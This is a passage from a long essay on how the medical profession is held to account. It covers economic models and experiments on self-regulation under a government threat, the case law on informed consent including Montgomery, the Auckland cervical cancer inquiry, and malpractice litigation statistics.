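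so the smallest fee that works is $180(1-p)^2$. Each investigation costs 10, which clients pay for in advance, and the value of clients' alternatives is spread evenly between 5 and 105. Van Koten and Ortmann give the payoffs in the last two columns below, and the other figures follow from their assumptions.

| Share of bad reports investigated | Success fee | Share of clients who take part | Self-regulator's payoff | Clients' payoff |
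|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

The self-regulator's payoff is the combined welfare of its members, and the clients' payoff is what they gain over their alternatives. With no investigations, a member keeps the whole benefit of a successful investment, and most clients stay away. At an investigation rate of 67 percent, clients do well but the member's fee is small. Without an outside threat, the self-regulator chooses a rate of 32 percent and gets a payoff of 17.

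### What a government can do by waiting

The next table adds a government that can also investigate. It knows less about the business, so each of its investigations costs 40 instead of 10. It sees what the self-regulator has chosen, then decides how much investigation to add to make clients as well off as possible. The first number in each cell is the self-regulator's payoff and the second is the clients'. Bold marks the government's best reply to each of the self-regulator's choices.

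| Self-regulator investigates | Government adds 0% | Government adds 32% | Government adds 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | **8, 6** |
| 32% | 17, 7 | **10, 9** | 0, 7 |
| 67% | **11, 13** | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

The self-regulator can no longer earn 17. If it investigates 32 percent of bad reports, the government investigates another 32 percent and the self-regulator earns 10. If it investigates none, the government investigates 67 percent and the self-regulator earns 8. It does best by investigating 67 percent itself, because the government then investigates none and the self-regulator earns 11.

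The reason is that the government tops up the total to about two thirds whatever the self-regulator does, so the self-regulator can't protect its members' fees by holding back. It can only decide who investigates. If the government does, clients pay four times as much for each investigation and some of them leave. DeMarzo and colleagues write that the self-regulator does "just enough to pre-empt" the government.

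Clients end up with 13 under the combination, compared with 7 from the self-regulator alone and 6 from the government alone. The government never investigates anyone, which makes its record hard to interpret. A government that never steps in may have frightened the profession into doing its job, or it may have no intention of ever acting.

### Testing the threat in a laboratory

Van Koten and Ortmann tested whether people would reach this result. In December 2011 they ran an experiment in Prague with 168 participants, in seven sessions of 24. Half played the self-regulator and half the government. They played ten rounds, each with a partner drawn at random from within their group of six. The instructions used neutral labels instead of words like "regulator". The first player chose from a payoff table, and the second saw that choice before responding. Participants earned about €14 on average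 for 50 minutes, more than four times the average Czech hourly wage.

In the early rounds, typically fewer than half of the pairs made both predicted choices. In the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent did. If pairs had chosen at random, 11 percent would have done so. Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the results support the predictions.

The participants who played the self-regulator did learn something, but less than the comparison with 11 percent suggests. By the last two rounds, those who played the government chose the best available reply more than 90 percent of the time, so a self-regulator who picked at random from three options would still have produced the predicted pair about 30 percent of the time. The self-regulators had the harder task, because they had to work out how the government would respond. They also had little incentive to do so in the baseline game, where the best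 choice paid 11 and the next best paid 10, a difference of about eight euro cents a round.

Results were similar when Van Koten and Ortmann offered six options instead of three, drew the game as a decision tree, or raised the investment's chance of success to 50 percent. But in the 50 percent version, the small number of options changed the prediction, so that the best play was for both sides to investigate at the low rate. Players who reached that outcome were thinking ahead but were not keeping the government out.

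The experiment also gave participants the payoffs and assumed that clients and agents would respond as the theory predicts. It is decent evidence that people can learn to anticipate a threat when they can see exactly what they would lose, but much weaker evidence that a real medical board would notice the threat or believe it.

### How expensive the outsider can be

Van Koten and Ortmann expected the gap between the two regulators' investigation costs to be particularly important, so they worked out payoffs for government costs of 20, 40 and 55. They found that investigation costs "do not have very large effects". The investment's chance of success mattered far more. In the model, outside review can be expensive and still keep a self-regulator honest, because the self-regulator makes sure that the government never has to investigate.

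One of their payoff tables appears to contain an error. For a government cost of 20 and a 25 percent chance of success, it gives almost the same payoffs as for a cost of 40, and lists 67 percent as the government's preferred rate of investigation in both cases. We can check this by working out a client's expected gain when the government does all the investigating at a cost of $c$ each:

$0.25\,[200 - 180(1-p)^2] + 0.75 \times 20 - 0.75\,pc$

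This is largest when $p = 1 - c/120$. The formula matches the printed tables for a cost of 40 (67 percent) and a cost of 55 (54 percent), but not for a cost of 20, where it gives 83 percent.

The paper's conclusion about payoffs still holds after the error is corrected. If the self-regulator investigates just enough to keep the government out, clients get about 14 when the government's cost is 20, 13 when it is 40, and 11 when it is 55. All three are well above the 7 they get without a threat.

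Outside this range, though, cost matters a great deal in the formula. As the government's investigations get more expensive, it would be willing to do fewer of them, so the self-regulator could investigate less and still keep it away. At a cost of about 82, the government would investigate only 32 percent of bad reports, which is the rate the self-regulator would have chosen anyway, so the threat would change nothing. In this example, outside investigation can cost several times as much as the profession's own and still be useful, but at eight times the cost it has no effect.

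These are also the costs of a government that investigates on its own initiative and spreads the expense across all clients. The model doesn't cover an injured patient who has to pay for a lawyer before anyone will look at her case.

### When the government can't see what the self-regulator does

The good result requires the self-regulator to choose its level of effort first, the government to see that choice, and the self-regulator then to stick to it. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, points out that a regulator's real effort often becomes visible only afterwards. A regulator could announce that it will investigate two thirds of suspicious reports and then quietly investigate one third.

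In the government table, if the government believes the announcement and does nothing, the self-regulator can raise its payoff from 11 to 17 by cutting its investigations from 67 to 32 percent. A government that expects this will investigate 32 percent itself. The self-regulator then gets a payoff of 14 by doing nothing and only 10 by continuing to investigate, so it stops. The government then has to go up to 67 percent, and at that point neither side can do better by changing its choice.

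The self-regulator ends up with 8 and clients with 6, compared with 11 and 13 when the self-regulator could commit itself. With these numbers, clients are also slightly worse off than under an unwatched self-regulator. But if the investment has a 50 percent chance of success, clients get 37 from this outcome and only 23 under an unwatched one.

Van Koten ran this version in the same Prague laboratory, with 216 participants and both sides choosing at the same time. By the last few rounds, 75 to 85 percent of pairs had reached the predicted bad outcome, and hardly any reached the outcome that was best for the pair. These participants reached the bad outcome more reliably than the earlier ones had reached the good one.

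His remedy is for the government to watch the self-regulator as well as its members. This oversight could be fairly light, because the government would only have to check that the self-regulator does what it announced and penalise it if it doesn't. The PSA's reviews of the GMC are a rough medical equivalent. Without something like them, outsiders have to rely on published counts of disciplinary actions, and Pennsylvania's drop to zero shows that these can be a poor measure of a board's effort.

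*Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (van Koten, 2021) argues that a self-regulator's inability to commit may require the government to oversee both the self-regulator and its members. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, already oversees brokers directly and also oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body to which many of them belong. Van Koten notes that critics think federal oversight is too strict and has made the self-regulator bureaucratic and inflexible.

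### Why a regulator might hide what it finds

The self-regulator described so far investigates too little but punishes every liar it catches. In *A model of self-regulation* (2001), Javier Núñez, an economist at the University of Chile, found that a self-regulator has little incentive either to monitor quality or to expose fraud.

When a medical board announces that it has caught a dangerous surgeon, patients may conclude that the board is vigilant or that the profession is full of dangerous surgeons. Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, explain that either conclusion can be rational. Suppose half of all regulators are vigilant and half are lax. If a vigilant regulator has an 80 percent chance of finding fraud and a lax one has a 20 percent chance, someone who hears of a case should think it 80 percent likely that the regulator is vigilant. If we swap the two chances, the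 figure drops to 20 percent and the regulator would rather hide the case. Theory alone can't tell us which situation is more realistic, because a vigilant regulator is better at catching each cheat but also has fewer cheats to catch.

Lima and Núñez tested this with 204 students in Santiago. Some played an organisation that sometimes caught a member giving poor service and then chose whether to disclose it. Others played the public, who saw only whether the organisation had disclosed anything and had to guess whether it was vigilant. The organisation earned more if the public guessed that it was vigilant, whether or not it was. In the sessions that described the game in these terms, organisations disclosed 88 percent of the cases they found when everyone knew that vigilant organisations caught more, and 35 percent when everyone knew that lax ones caught more.

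When nobody knew which kind caught more, the rates were 73 and 50 percent, and the public's guesses did not fit either theory well. Lima and Núñez think this uncertainty is closer to real life, and conclude that a self-regulator's reputation gives it only a weak and ambiguous reason to be honest. The experiment fixed each organisation's vigilance in advance, so it tests only whether regulators disclose what they find, not how hard they would look.

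An earlier paper, Núñez (2000), *A repeated game of self regulation*, deals with effort. Here customers take their business elsewhere whenever a fraud becomes public. A self-regulator that has found one will always hide it, because disclosure guarantees the loss of customers, while silence brings it only if the story leaks. It may still want to be vigilant, since less fraud means fewer secrets to leak. Vigilance is worth its cost $c$ in each period only if

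$c < (\pi_H - \pi_L)\,\dfrac{\gamma\delta\,(p_l - p_h)}{1 - \delta(1 - \gamma p_l)}$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_L$ are the self-regulator's earnings before and after a scandal, $\gamma$ is the chance that a discovered fraud leaks, and $\delta$ is how much it values next year's earnings relative to this year's. The chance that it finds fraud is $p_l$ if it is lax and $p_h$ if it is vigilant.

Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.9, and that a lax regulator finds fraud half the time and a vigilant one a fifth of the time. If no discoveries leak, the self-regulator will spend nothing on vigilance. If 1 percent leak, it will spend less than 3 percent of the earnings at stake. If 10 percent leak, it will spend up to 19 percent, and if half of them leak, up to 42 percent.

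Núñez shows that a self-regulator may still not be vigilant even when the condition holds, because if customers expect no vigilance and pay accordingly, it has no reason to provide any. The condition also requires vigilance to reduce the number of frauds the regulator finds, whereas in the reputation game disclosure benefits the regulator only if vigilant regulators find more. The two differ because customers in the repeated game treat every scandal as bad news.

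Núñez suggests two ways for a public regulator to help. It could look for fraud itself, which requires expertise, or it could read the self-regulator's internal reports, interview its staff and publish what the self-regulator had found. The second approach partly answers the objection that outsiders can't judge professional work, because the professionals have already judged it and the outsider only has to make their findings public.

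In a later paper, *Can self regulation work?* (2007), Núñez considers members who can bribe the self-regulator to cover up a fraud and spare them an outside punishment. Bribes can work even when exposing the fraud would have improved the self-regulator's reputation. Yet he finds that a bribed self-regulator still produces more vigilance and less fraud than no self-regulation. One plausible reason is that the self-regulator has to catch a member before it can collect a bribe, and the bribe then works a bit like a fine.

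Even so, a self-regulator can be worse for customers than none. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) points out that customers can also punish agents who report bad results by damaging their reputations. This method is crude because it also punishes honest agents who were just unlucky. A self-regulator's investigations are more precise, but they can displace the customers' own penalties and leave agents better off and customers worse off.

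### What the models leave out

All these models assume that the self-regulator looks after its own interests or those of its members. Medical boards have a legal duty to protect the public, and many of their members presumably take it seriously, so the assumption is too harsh for some of them. The assumptions about governments may also be too generous. The government in the DeMarzo model wants what is best for clients, and van Koten notes that the results change little if it also gives some weight to agents' interests. But a legislature that took its lead from organised medicine might never carry out the threat.

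The regulator in the DeMarzo model also has no budget limit, because clients pay for every investigation. Georgia's board, by contrast, has a backlog and can't keep most of the fees it collects. A threat to take over its work would give it a reason to investigate more doctors but no money to do so.

The models also leave out loyalty. Van Koten and Ortmann mention personal feelings only as a problem for laboratory experiments, where participants may care about each other in a way that organisations do not. But individuals vote on a medical board's decisions. Even if government intervention would hurt the whole profession, a member who votes to let a colleague off bears only a tiny part of that loss, and ending his career may trouble her much more.

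The models' most important omission for medicine is honest disagreement. In the DeMarzo model, an investigation reveals whether the agent lied, so more investigation always means less cheating. But two competent surgeons can look at the same records and disagree about whether a third waited too long to operate again. More investigation would then punish some good doctors as well as bad ones, and could make others avoid risky patients. If a board cleared the surgeon, the government also couldn't easily tell whether the board had been lenient or had made a sound clinical judgment. For the surgeon who nicked a patient's bowel and then rewrote his notes, the models are a reasonable guide to how a board might treat the forgery, but a poor guide to how it should judge the operation.

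## Patient consent as a check on professional judgment

Most checks on a doctor start after something has gone wrong, when a patient who has been hurt complains, sues or asks a board to act. Informed consent comes earlier, because a doctor can't go ahead with a treatment the patient refuses. The patient doesn't need a lawyer to refuse and doesn't have to prove anything.

This veto is limited. A patient can refuse an operation, but she can't make a doctor perform a different one. When she consents, she agrees to a plan but has no control over how well the doctor carries it out. The woman whose surgeon nicked her bowel could have declined surgery after hearing that such injuries happen, but no consent form would have protected her from having her fever ignored for three days or her notes forged.

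Arrow's point that patients can't judge medical care matters less for consent than it does elsewhere. A patient considering an operation has to decide whether, say, a one in ten chance of a bad complication is worth it to her, and the doctor is no expert on that. She can decide without rating the surgeon's technique, but she needs the doctor to tell her the risk, so courts have mostly argued about what doctors have to disclose.

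### Who decides what a patient must be told

English courts at first let doctors decide which risks to tell patients about. In *Bolam* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. The rule covered advice as well as treatment, so a doctor who did not mention a risk was not negligent if such a body would not have mentioned it either.

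The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reconsidered the rule for warnings in *Sidaway* (1985), and its judges gave several answers, which the UK Supreme Court reviewed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Lord Diplock wanted to apply *Bolam* to everything. He thought that mentioning a risk could only put a patient off treatment she needed, though he accepted that a judge, as a "highly educated man of experience", would naturally want to know. Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide and would have required doctors to disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would think significant. Lord Bridge, whose position was in between, thought medical evidence would normally settle whether a doctor should have given a warning, but a judge could overrule that evidence when a warning was obviously necessary, for example about a 10 percent risk of a stroke. He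 also thought a doctor had to answer truthfully if a patient asked about specific risks.

The High Court of Australia found a flaw in that last exception in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). If medical opinion decides what a patient should be told, her question can't make any difference, because it doesn't change that opinion. The patient in that case was already blind in one eye and had asked anxiously about risks, but her doctor did not warn her that surgery might blind her in the other. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

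A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had adopted a patient standard twenty years earlier, in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), after a surgeon failed to mention a small risk of paralysis from a back operation. American states are still split roughly evenly between this standard and a professional one like *Bolam*. Under a professional standard, a patient who sues generally needs a doctor to testify that other doctors would have warned her. She still needs medical evidence about the size of the risk under a patient standard, but a judge or jury can decide for themselves whether that risk mattered.

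### Montgomery

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers faced a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck after the head comes out. Staff can usually free the baby. The court put the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm in these cases at about 0.2 percent, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord at less than 0.1 percent.

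Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She later said that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that if she warned diabetic women about shoulder dystocia, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she did not think was in their interests.

McLellan had also made a mistake by her own standards. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated that he would weigh 3.9 kilograms at 38 weeks, but she had arranged to induce labour five days after that. She accepted in court that an estimate for the later date would have been over 4 kilograms. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. His shoulder stuck, and lack of oxygen during the 12 minutes before McLellan freed him caused cerebral palsy. A caesarean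 would have avoided the injury.

The Scottish courts applied *Bolam* and ruled against Montgomery. Experts for the health board testified that it was reasonable to say nothing when serious harm was so unlikely. The courts also held that her worries were too general to count as a question about specific risks. As the Supreme Court pointed out, this rule is awkward because the patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it.

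The Supreme Court replaced *Bolam* with the Australian test, and the result changed for two reasons. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether the risk was material. The Supreme Court also considered the 9 to 10 percent chance of shoulder dystocia, which is itself frightening and dangerous for the mother, while the Scottish courts had concentrated on the tiny chance of a grave injury to the baby. A planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby. Any reasonable woman in her position would have wanted to know this.

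Montgomery still had to show that a warning would have made a difference. The trial judge thought she would have gone ahead with a vaginal birth anyway. But her doctor, McLellan, had testified that she gave no warning because Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean, and the Supreme Court relied heavily on that evidence in finding for Montgomery.

The court's main argument was that some doctors may disclose less than others because they have less respect for their patients' choices, not because they disagree about medicine, and that *Bolam* would protect them anyway. The GMC's guidance supports this argument. In the 1998 editions, the GMC already told doctors to inform patients in broadly the way the court later required, but nobody mentioned those editions in the Scottish proceedings. The Scottish courts deferred to the expert witnesses, and so held McLellan to a lower standard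 than her profession had set in writing.

Doctors can still withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not because they expect her to make a choice they consider wrong. The court accepted that its test would make lawsuits harder to predict. It answered the objection that appointments are too short for these conversations by saying that hurried doctors are among those who most need a legal duty to have them. The court also suggested that informed patients may be less likely to sue, which is plausible, but it gave no evidence for this.

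### Doctors still choose the options

Patients can't choose a treatment they have never heard of. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2023, concerned a man who twice went into hospital with chest pains and saw the same cardiologist each time. She did not prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs or discuss them with him, because she did not think they were appropriate. He died in April 2012. The claimants argued that the drugs were a reasonable alternative and that she should have told him about them.

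The court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the *Bolam* test still determines which alternatives are reasonable, so a doctor need not mention a treatment she has ruled out if a responsible body of doctors would support that decision. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that she can't use this rule to present only her favourite treatment. Once she has identified several reasonable treatments, she should normally tell the patient about all of them.

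The law firm CMS's *(Un)Reasonable alternative treatment* describes *McCulloch* as a decision in which the court "rows back" on *Montgomery*, which is probably too strong. The court in *Montgomery* had already treated working out the options as a matter of professional skill, and Montgomery herself would still win, since McLellan accepted that she would have performed a caesarean if asked. *McCulloch* matters most when doctors disagree about whether an alternative is any good. A patient might particularly want to hear both views then, but her doctor can lawfully leave one out.

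### The New Zealand cervical cancer study

At National Women's Hospital in Auckland, doctors did not give patients the choice. In 1966 the hospital approved a proposal by Herbert Green, an associate professor, to study carcinoma in situ, a condition in which abnormal cells on the surface of the cervix have not yet invaded deeper tissue. Most doctors elsewhere already believed that it could turn into cancer, and normally removed the affected tissue. Green believed that it did not, and tried to prove this by following women he had given little or no treatment.

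Judge Silvia Cartwright investigated the study in 1987 and 1988. Sandra Coney's *Timeline of the Enquiry* summarises Cartwright's findings with page references. Coney co-wrote the magazine article that led to the inquiry, so she is not a neutral source, but much of her summary consists of direct quotations.

By the end of 1969, three of Green's patients had developed invasive cancer and a colleague, Dr McIndoe, was raising concerns. Appendices listed in the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Report Files* include memoranda by McIndoe from December 1973 and Dr McLean from May 1974. The two men and the hospital's medical superintendent also complained formally to the head of the Auckland Hospital Board, who did not think the matter was urgent. In 1975 an internal working party wrote its own narrow terms of reference and avoided asking whether the study was putting patients at risk of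 cancer. Cartwright thought it had confused "etiquette with ethics" while trying to repair relations between colleagues.

The hospital's ethics committee was no better. Most of the research proposals it considered came from the department of its chairman, Professor D. G. Bonham (not to be confused with the London physician). Some came from Bonham himself, and he never stepped aside. Coke's objection to judges who are also parties would have applied here. McIndoe, McLean and two others published the results of Green's cases in a medical journal in 1984, and Cartwright found no noticeable reaction at the hospital. The *Metro* magazine article appeared in June 1987, and according to the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Inquiry*, the government set up an inquiry within ten days.

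Cartwright interviewed 81 of the women, and only one had known that she was part of a study. Few had any grievance. Cartwright concluded that most knew so little about their condition that they had "no basis from which to formulate a complaint". By keeping the women uninformed, the hospital deprived them of their veto and of any reason to use later checks.

Cartwright's "firm view" was that fewer of the women would have developed invasive cancer if the hospital had informed them. This seems likely, though nobody can test it. Green would have explained the study himself, and he sincerely thought the condition was harmless, so he might have persuaded many of them. But an honest explanation would have had to mention that other doctors removed this tissue, and at least some women would presumably have asked for that or gone elsewhere. Cartwright also held that consent would not have excused Green,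 because the study was badly designed.

NZHistory's *Cartwright Report condemns cervical cancer treatment* notes that several critics of her report, including the historian Linda Bryder, deny that there was an "unfortunate experiment" and regard the hospital's treatment as unexceptional for its time. *University of Auckland*, a page on the same website as Coney's timeline, reports Professor Charlotte Paul's reply that Green had removed cases of invasive cancer from his published findings, which led both his contemporaries and Bryder to underestimate the danger. This dispute is mostly about whether Green's treatment was bad. Even if Bryder is right about the treatment, that doesn't show that the women had been told what he was doing.

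### How much patients understand

Doctors now routinely ask patients to sign consent forms, but a signature is weak evidence that a patient has made a choice. *Surgical informed consent practice and associated factors among adult postoperative patients* surveyed 310 patients in public hospitals in Mekelle, Ethiopia, in 2023 and 2024. In 99 percent of cases the patient or a relative had signed a form, but only 56 percent of patients said anyone had told them about possible complications, and 15 percent said anyone had told them whether there were alternatives.

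Patients also miss or forget much of what doctors do tell them. Kurt, Ucar and Atac (2016), in *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention*, questioned 400 patients in a Turkish teaching hospital three days after surgery. About a quarter knew the name of their operation, although nearly three quarters said a doctor had given them information about it.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of people who had agreed to take part in clinical trials. In most of the studies, most participants knew they could withdraw. Far fewer understood the risks, and in one study in Mali only 7 percent knew about the side effects. Participants also overestimated their own understanding. In an Argentine study, 51 percent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 percent scored highly on a test.

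Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients probably understand no more in ordinary care than in trials, because researchers tend to explain trials more carefully. That is a reasonable guess, but trials also involve ideas such as randomisation and placebos that most surgical patients never need to learn. Many of the studies also tested memory, one of them up to five years after patients had consented, and a patient may understand a risk well enough when deciding but forget it later.

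Better explanations improve patients' understanding. A British project with 160 orthopaedic patients, included in *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, compared standard forms with forms written for the particular knee operation. Understanding rose from just under 60 percent with the standard forms to just over 80 percent with the specific ones. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian volunteers a short description of an imaginary diagnostic procedure, and they answered an average of 6.8 out of 8 questions correctly. The volunteers were recruited online, were mostly well educated and had an average age of 32, and none of them was ill and waiting for the procedure. The result shows that many people can follow a clear explanation in good conditions, which hospitals rarely offer.

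Doctors also vary widely in what they disclose. *Examining the variation in consent in general surgery* asked 86 participants which risks they would mention when taking a patient's consent, and the number ranged from 4 to 23. Some patients probably hear too little to make a decision, while others get a list too long to take in. The Supreme Court held in *Montgomery* that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information".

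### When a patient can't really refuse

Even a patient who understands everything may be unable in practice to refuse treatment. If she is unconscious and needs treatment urgently, doctors may legally treat her without her consent. A conscious patient in an emergency keeps her right to refuse but has little time to use it. Montgomery needed to be warned of the risk weeks before the birth. By the time her baby's shoulder stuck, she had no useful decision left to make, and she was soon under general anaesthetic.

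Refusal can also have very little effect if the patient has nowhere else to go. In a town with one surgeon, a patient who turns him down has to travel or do without the operation, while the surgeon may lose only one case from a long waiting list. The self-regulator in DeMarzo's model became stricter as clients' alternatives improved, and the same reasoning applies to a single doctor. Pregnancy is a clear example, as Lady Hale pointed out in *Montgomery*. The baby has to be delivered somehow, so a right to refuse a vaginal birth is useful only to a woman who can have a caesarean instead.

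The hardest problem is false or missing information, because a patient can't tell that a doctor has left something out. Ethics experts who advised the UK's Infected Blood Inquiry confirmed that doctors must tell patients about material risks even if that might lead them to refuse treatment. But a doctor who expects a refusal has the strongest reason to keep quiet, as McLellan did. Cartwright met women who were sure they had received full and accurate information when they had not.

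### Does imperfect consent still deter?

A defender of consent can reply that it works as a check even if some patients don't understand. A doctor with a bad plan has to explain it to many people, and some of them will ask questions, search online or talk to a relative who knows medicine (Montgomery's mother and sister were both doctors). Suppose only one patient in twenty would spot the problem and object. The chance that a doctor could propose the plan to 100 patients without an objection is then $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. A doctor who expects an objection may drop the plan before proposing it to anyone.

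Some evidence suggests that information changes what people decide. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of clinical trials, which found that people given more information and more time to think tended to be less willing to take part. McLellan likewise believed that her patients would act on a warning, which is why she kept quiet.

But the calculation assumes that the doctor gives all 100 patients an honest explanation and that each has a separate chance of noticing the problem. If he tells none of them, as Green did, they all miss it, however many there are. So consent can deter doctors from proposing bad treatment only if something else deters them from hiding the problem.

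The claim in *Montgomery* was for negligence. To win such a claim, a patient has to show that she was harmed by a risk the doctor should have disclosed, and that she would have avoided the harm if she had known. A doctor who never warns patients about a rare complication can therefore go years before any of them is able to sue him for it.

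## Malpractice liability as a check from the courts

The woman whose surgeon nicked her bowel had no chance to refuse the parts of her care that went wrong, but she can sue him for them. She doesn't need the medical board's permission, and a judge and jury will decide the case instead of the surgeon's colleagues. They can order him to compensate her, but they can't take away his licence. To sue, she needs a lawyer who will take the case and usually a doctor who will testify for her, and most patients injured by bad care never sue.

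### What the patient has to prove

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists four things that the patient must show. First, the surgeon had a duty to treat her, which is easy to prove. Second, he breached that duty by falling below professional standards. The nick may not count as a breach, because it can happen to competent surgeons, but dismissing her fever for three days probably does. Third, the breach injured her, meaning that the delay left her worse off than prompt treatment would have. Fourth, she suffered losses that a court can compensate, such as lost wages, the cost of another operation, or pain. The forged notes did not injure her, so they don't give her a claim by themselves, but a jury that hears about them may stop believing the surgeon on everything else.

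Jurors don't know how quickly a surgeon should react to a fever, so each side calls doctors as expert witnesses. In *Medical Malpractice Law* (2022), David Studdert and M. A. Hall imagine a woman of 50 whose first mammogram is clear and whose doctor tells her to come back "in a few years". Twenty-seven months later she has stage 3 breast cancer. Her expert testifies about what many doctors and the consensus guidelines recommend.

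The court is therefore an outside check that applies the profession's own standard. American malpractice law generally defers to medical custom, much as *Bolam* does in England, though about half the states make an exception for suits over undisclosed risks. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, write that in effect "physicians determine their own standards".

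They use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose a precaution, such as a scan, costs a doctor $C$ and brings a patient with a disease of severity $s$ a benefit of $B(s)$, which grows with severity. Doctors should take the precaution whenever $B(s) > C$. But suppose they generally underestimate the benefit, so that on a severity scale from 0 to 1, nearly all of them start scanning at 0.6 when they should start at 0.4. A court that judges doctors by customary practice will also set the threshold at 0.6. A doctor who waits until 0.8 can lose a lawsuit, but patients between 0.4 and 0.6 have no claim, because the whole profession is making the same mistake. This kind of liability can bring lagging doctors up to the customary standard, but it does little to raise that standard.

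Malpractice liability is still a useful check. No surgical custom allows a surgeon to ignore a fever for three days after a bowel operation, and a jury has less reason than a board of doctors to be lenient with one who does.

### Who pays, and which injuries are worth a lawsuit

Most American doctors carry malpractice insurance, so the insurer normally pays the patient. KevinMD's *The dysfunctional medical malpractice marketplace and tort reform* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor who thinks most complications are errors of nature, points out that the insurer also funds the lawyers on both sides. The doctor's lawyer charges by the hour. The patient's lawyer charges a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the patient receives, and gets nothing if the patient loses.

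In a later draft of their paper, Frakes and Jena (2015) note that malpractice premiums typically don't depend on a doctor's own record of claims, which weakens the financial incentive to be careful. But insurance can't protect doctors from the stress of a lawsuit, the lost time or damage to their reputation. Patients may also sue the hospital, and a settlement in the hospital's name alone can keep the doctor's name out of the National Practitioner Data Bank.

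The contingency fee lets a patient with no savings sue, but it also makes her lawyer treat the case as an investment. According to *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2019), about 70 percent of claims end without payment, and the average payment is roughly $356,000. A lawyer who takes a third of an average payment, with a 30 percent chance of getting it, can expect about $36,000. For an injury worth $60,000, the expected fee is only $6,000, which might not even cover the expert witnesses. Good lawyers pick cases with better odds than these, but they will still turn away many patients with sound claims for small injuries.

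Some states limit lawyers' fees. Connecticut allows a third of the first $300,000 and progressively less above that, down to 10 percent of anything over $1.2 million. These limits leave more money for patients who win, but make complicated cases less attractive to lawyers.

Few malpractice claims reach a jury, according to Studdert and Hall's figures, quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022). Fewer than one claim in 20 ends in a verdict, and patients lose about 80 percent of the trials. About a third of claims end in a settlement with a payment, and the rest fail before trial. In most paid cases, then, the two sides bargain under the threat of a trial, based on what a jury might do. This process is expensive. Frakes and Jena cite an estimate that legal costs and insurers' overheads come to more than $7 billion a year.

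### How many injured patients sue

The best-known comparison of injuries with lawsuits, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, is now dated because it examined New York State hospital records from 1984. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) describes how nurses and records analysts screened about 30,000 randomly chosen records for signs of trouble and passed 7,743 of them to doctors. Two doctors independently read each of these records. They looked for adverse events, meaning injuries from medical care rather than from the disease, that had prolonged the patient's stay or left a disability at discharge. They then judged whether negligence was to blame.

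The Harvard Medical Practice Study found adverse events in 3.7 percent of hospital stays in New York in 1984 and attributed 27.6 percent of these to negligence, or about one negligent injury per 100 stays. It estimated that negligence caused 27,179 injuries across the state that year, including 6,895 deaths.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the same records with malpractice claims from across the state. Of the 280 patients in the sample with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim, or about 1.5 percent after weighting. With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from almost nothing to 3.2 percent.

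New York had 3,570 claims in all, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries, but fewer than one victim in eight sued, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients who, in the reviewers' opinion, had not suffered a negligent injury. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* emphasises that 26 of the 51 claims in the sample involved no sign of medical injury. The company insures doctors against malpractice suits, so it has an interest in this point, but Localio and colleagues' own summary shows the same problem.

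However, the reviewers were not very reliable judges of negligence. A second team reread the records from two hospitals and agreed with the first team's verdict on negligence 93 percent of the time, but negligence was so rare that two teams who said "no" almost every time would also have agreed on most records. The kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.24. Some of the supposedly baseless claims may therefore have been sound, and some of the 280 injuries may not have been caused by negligence.

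Courts are also better at sorting claims than patients and lawyers are at bringing them. Studdert and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paid claims were much more likely than unpaid ones to involve substandard care. About one in six claims that deserve payment gets nothing, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's "Big Data and Deterrence" (2015), a review on the legal website Jotwell. That error rate is serious, but the larger problem is the patients who never make a claim.

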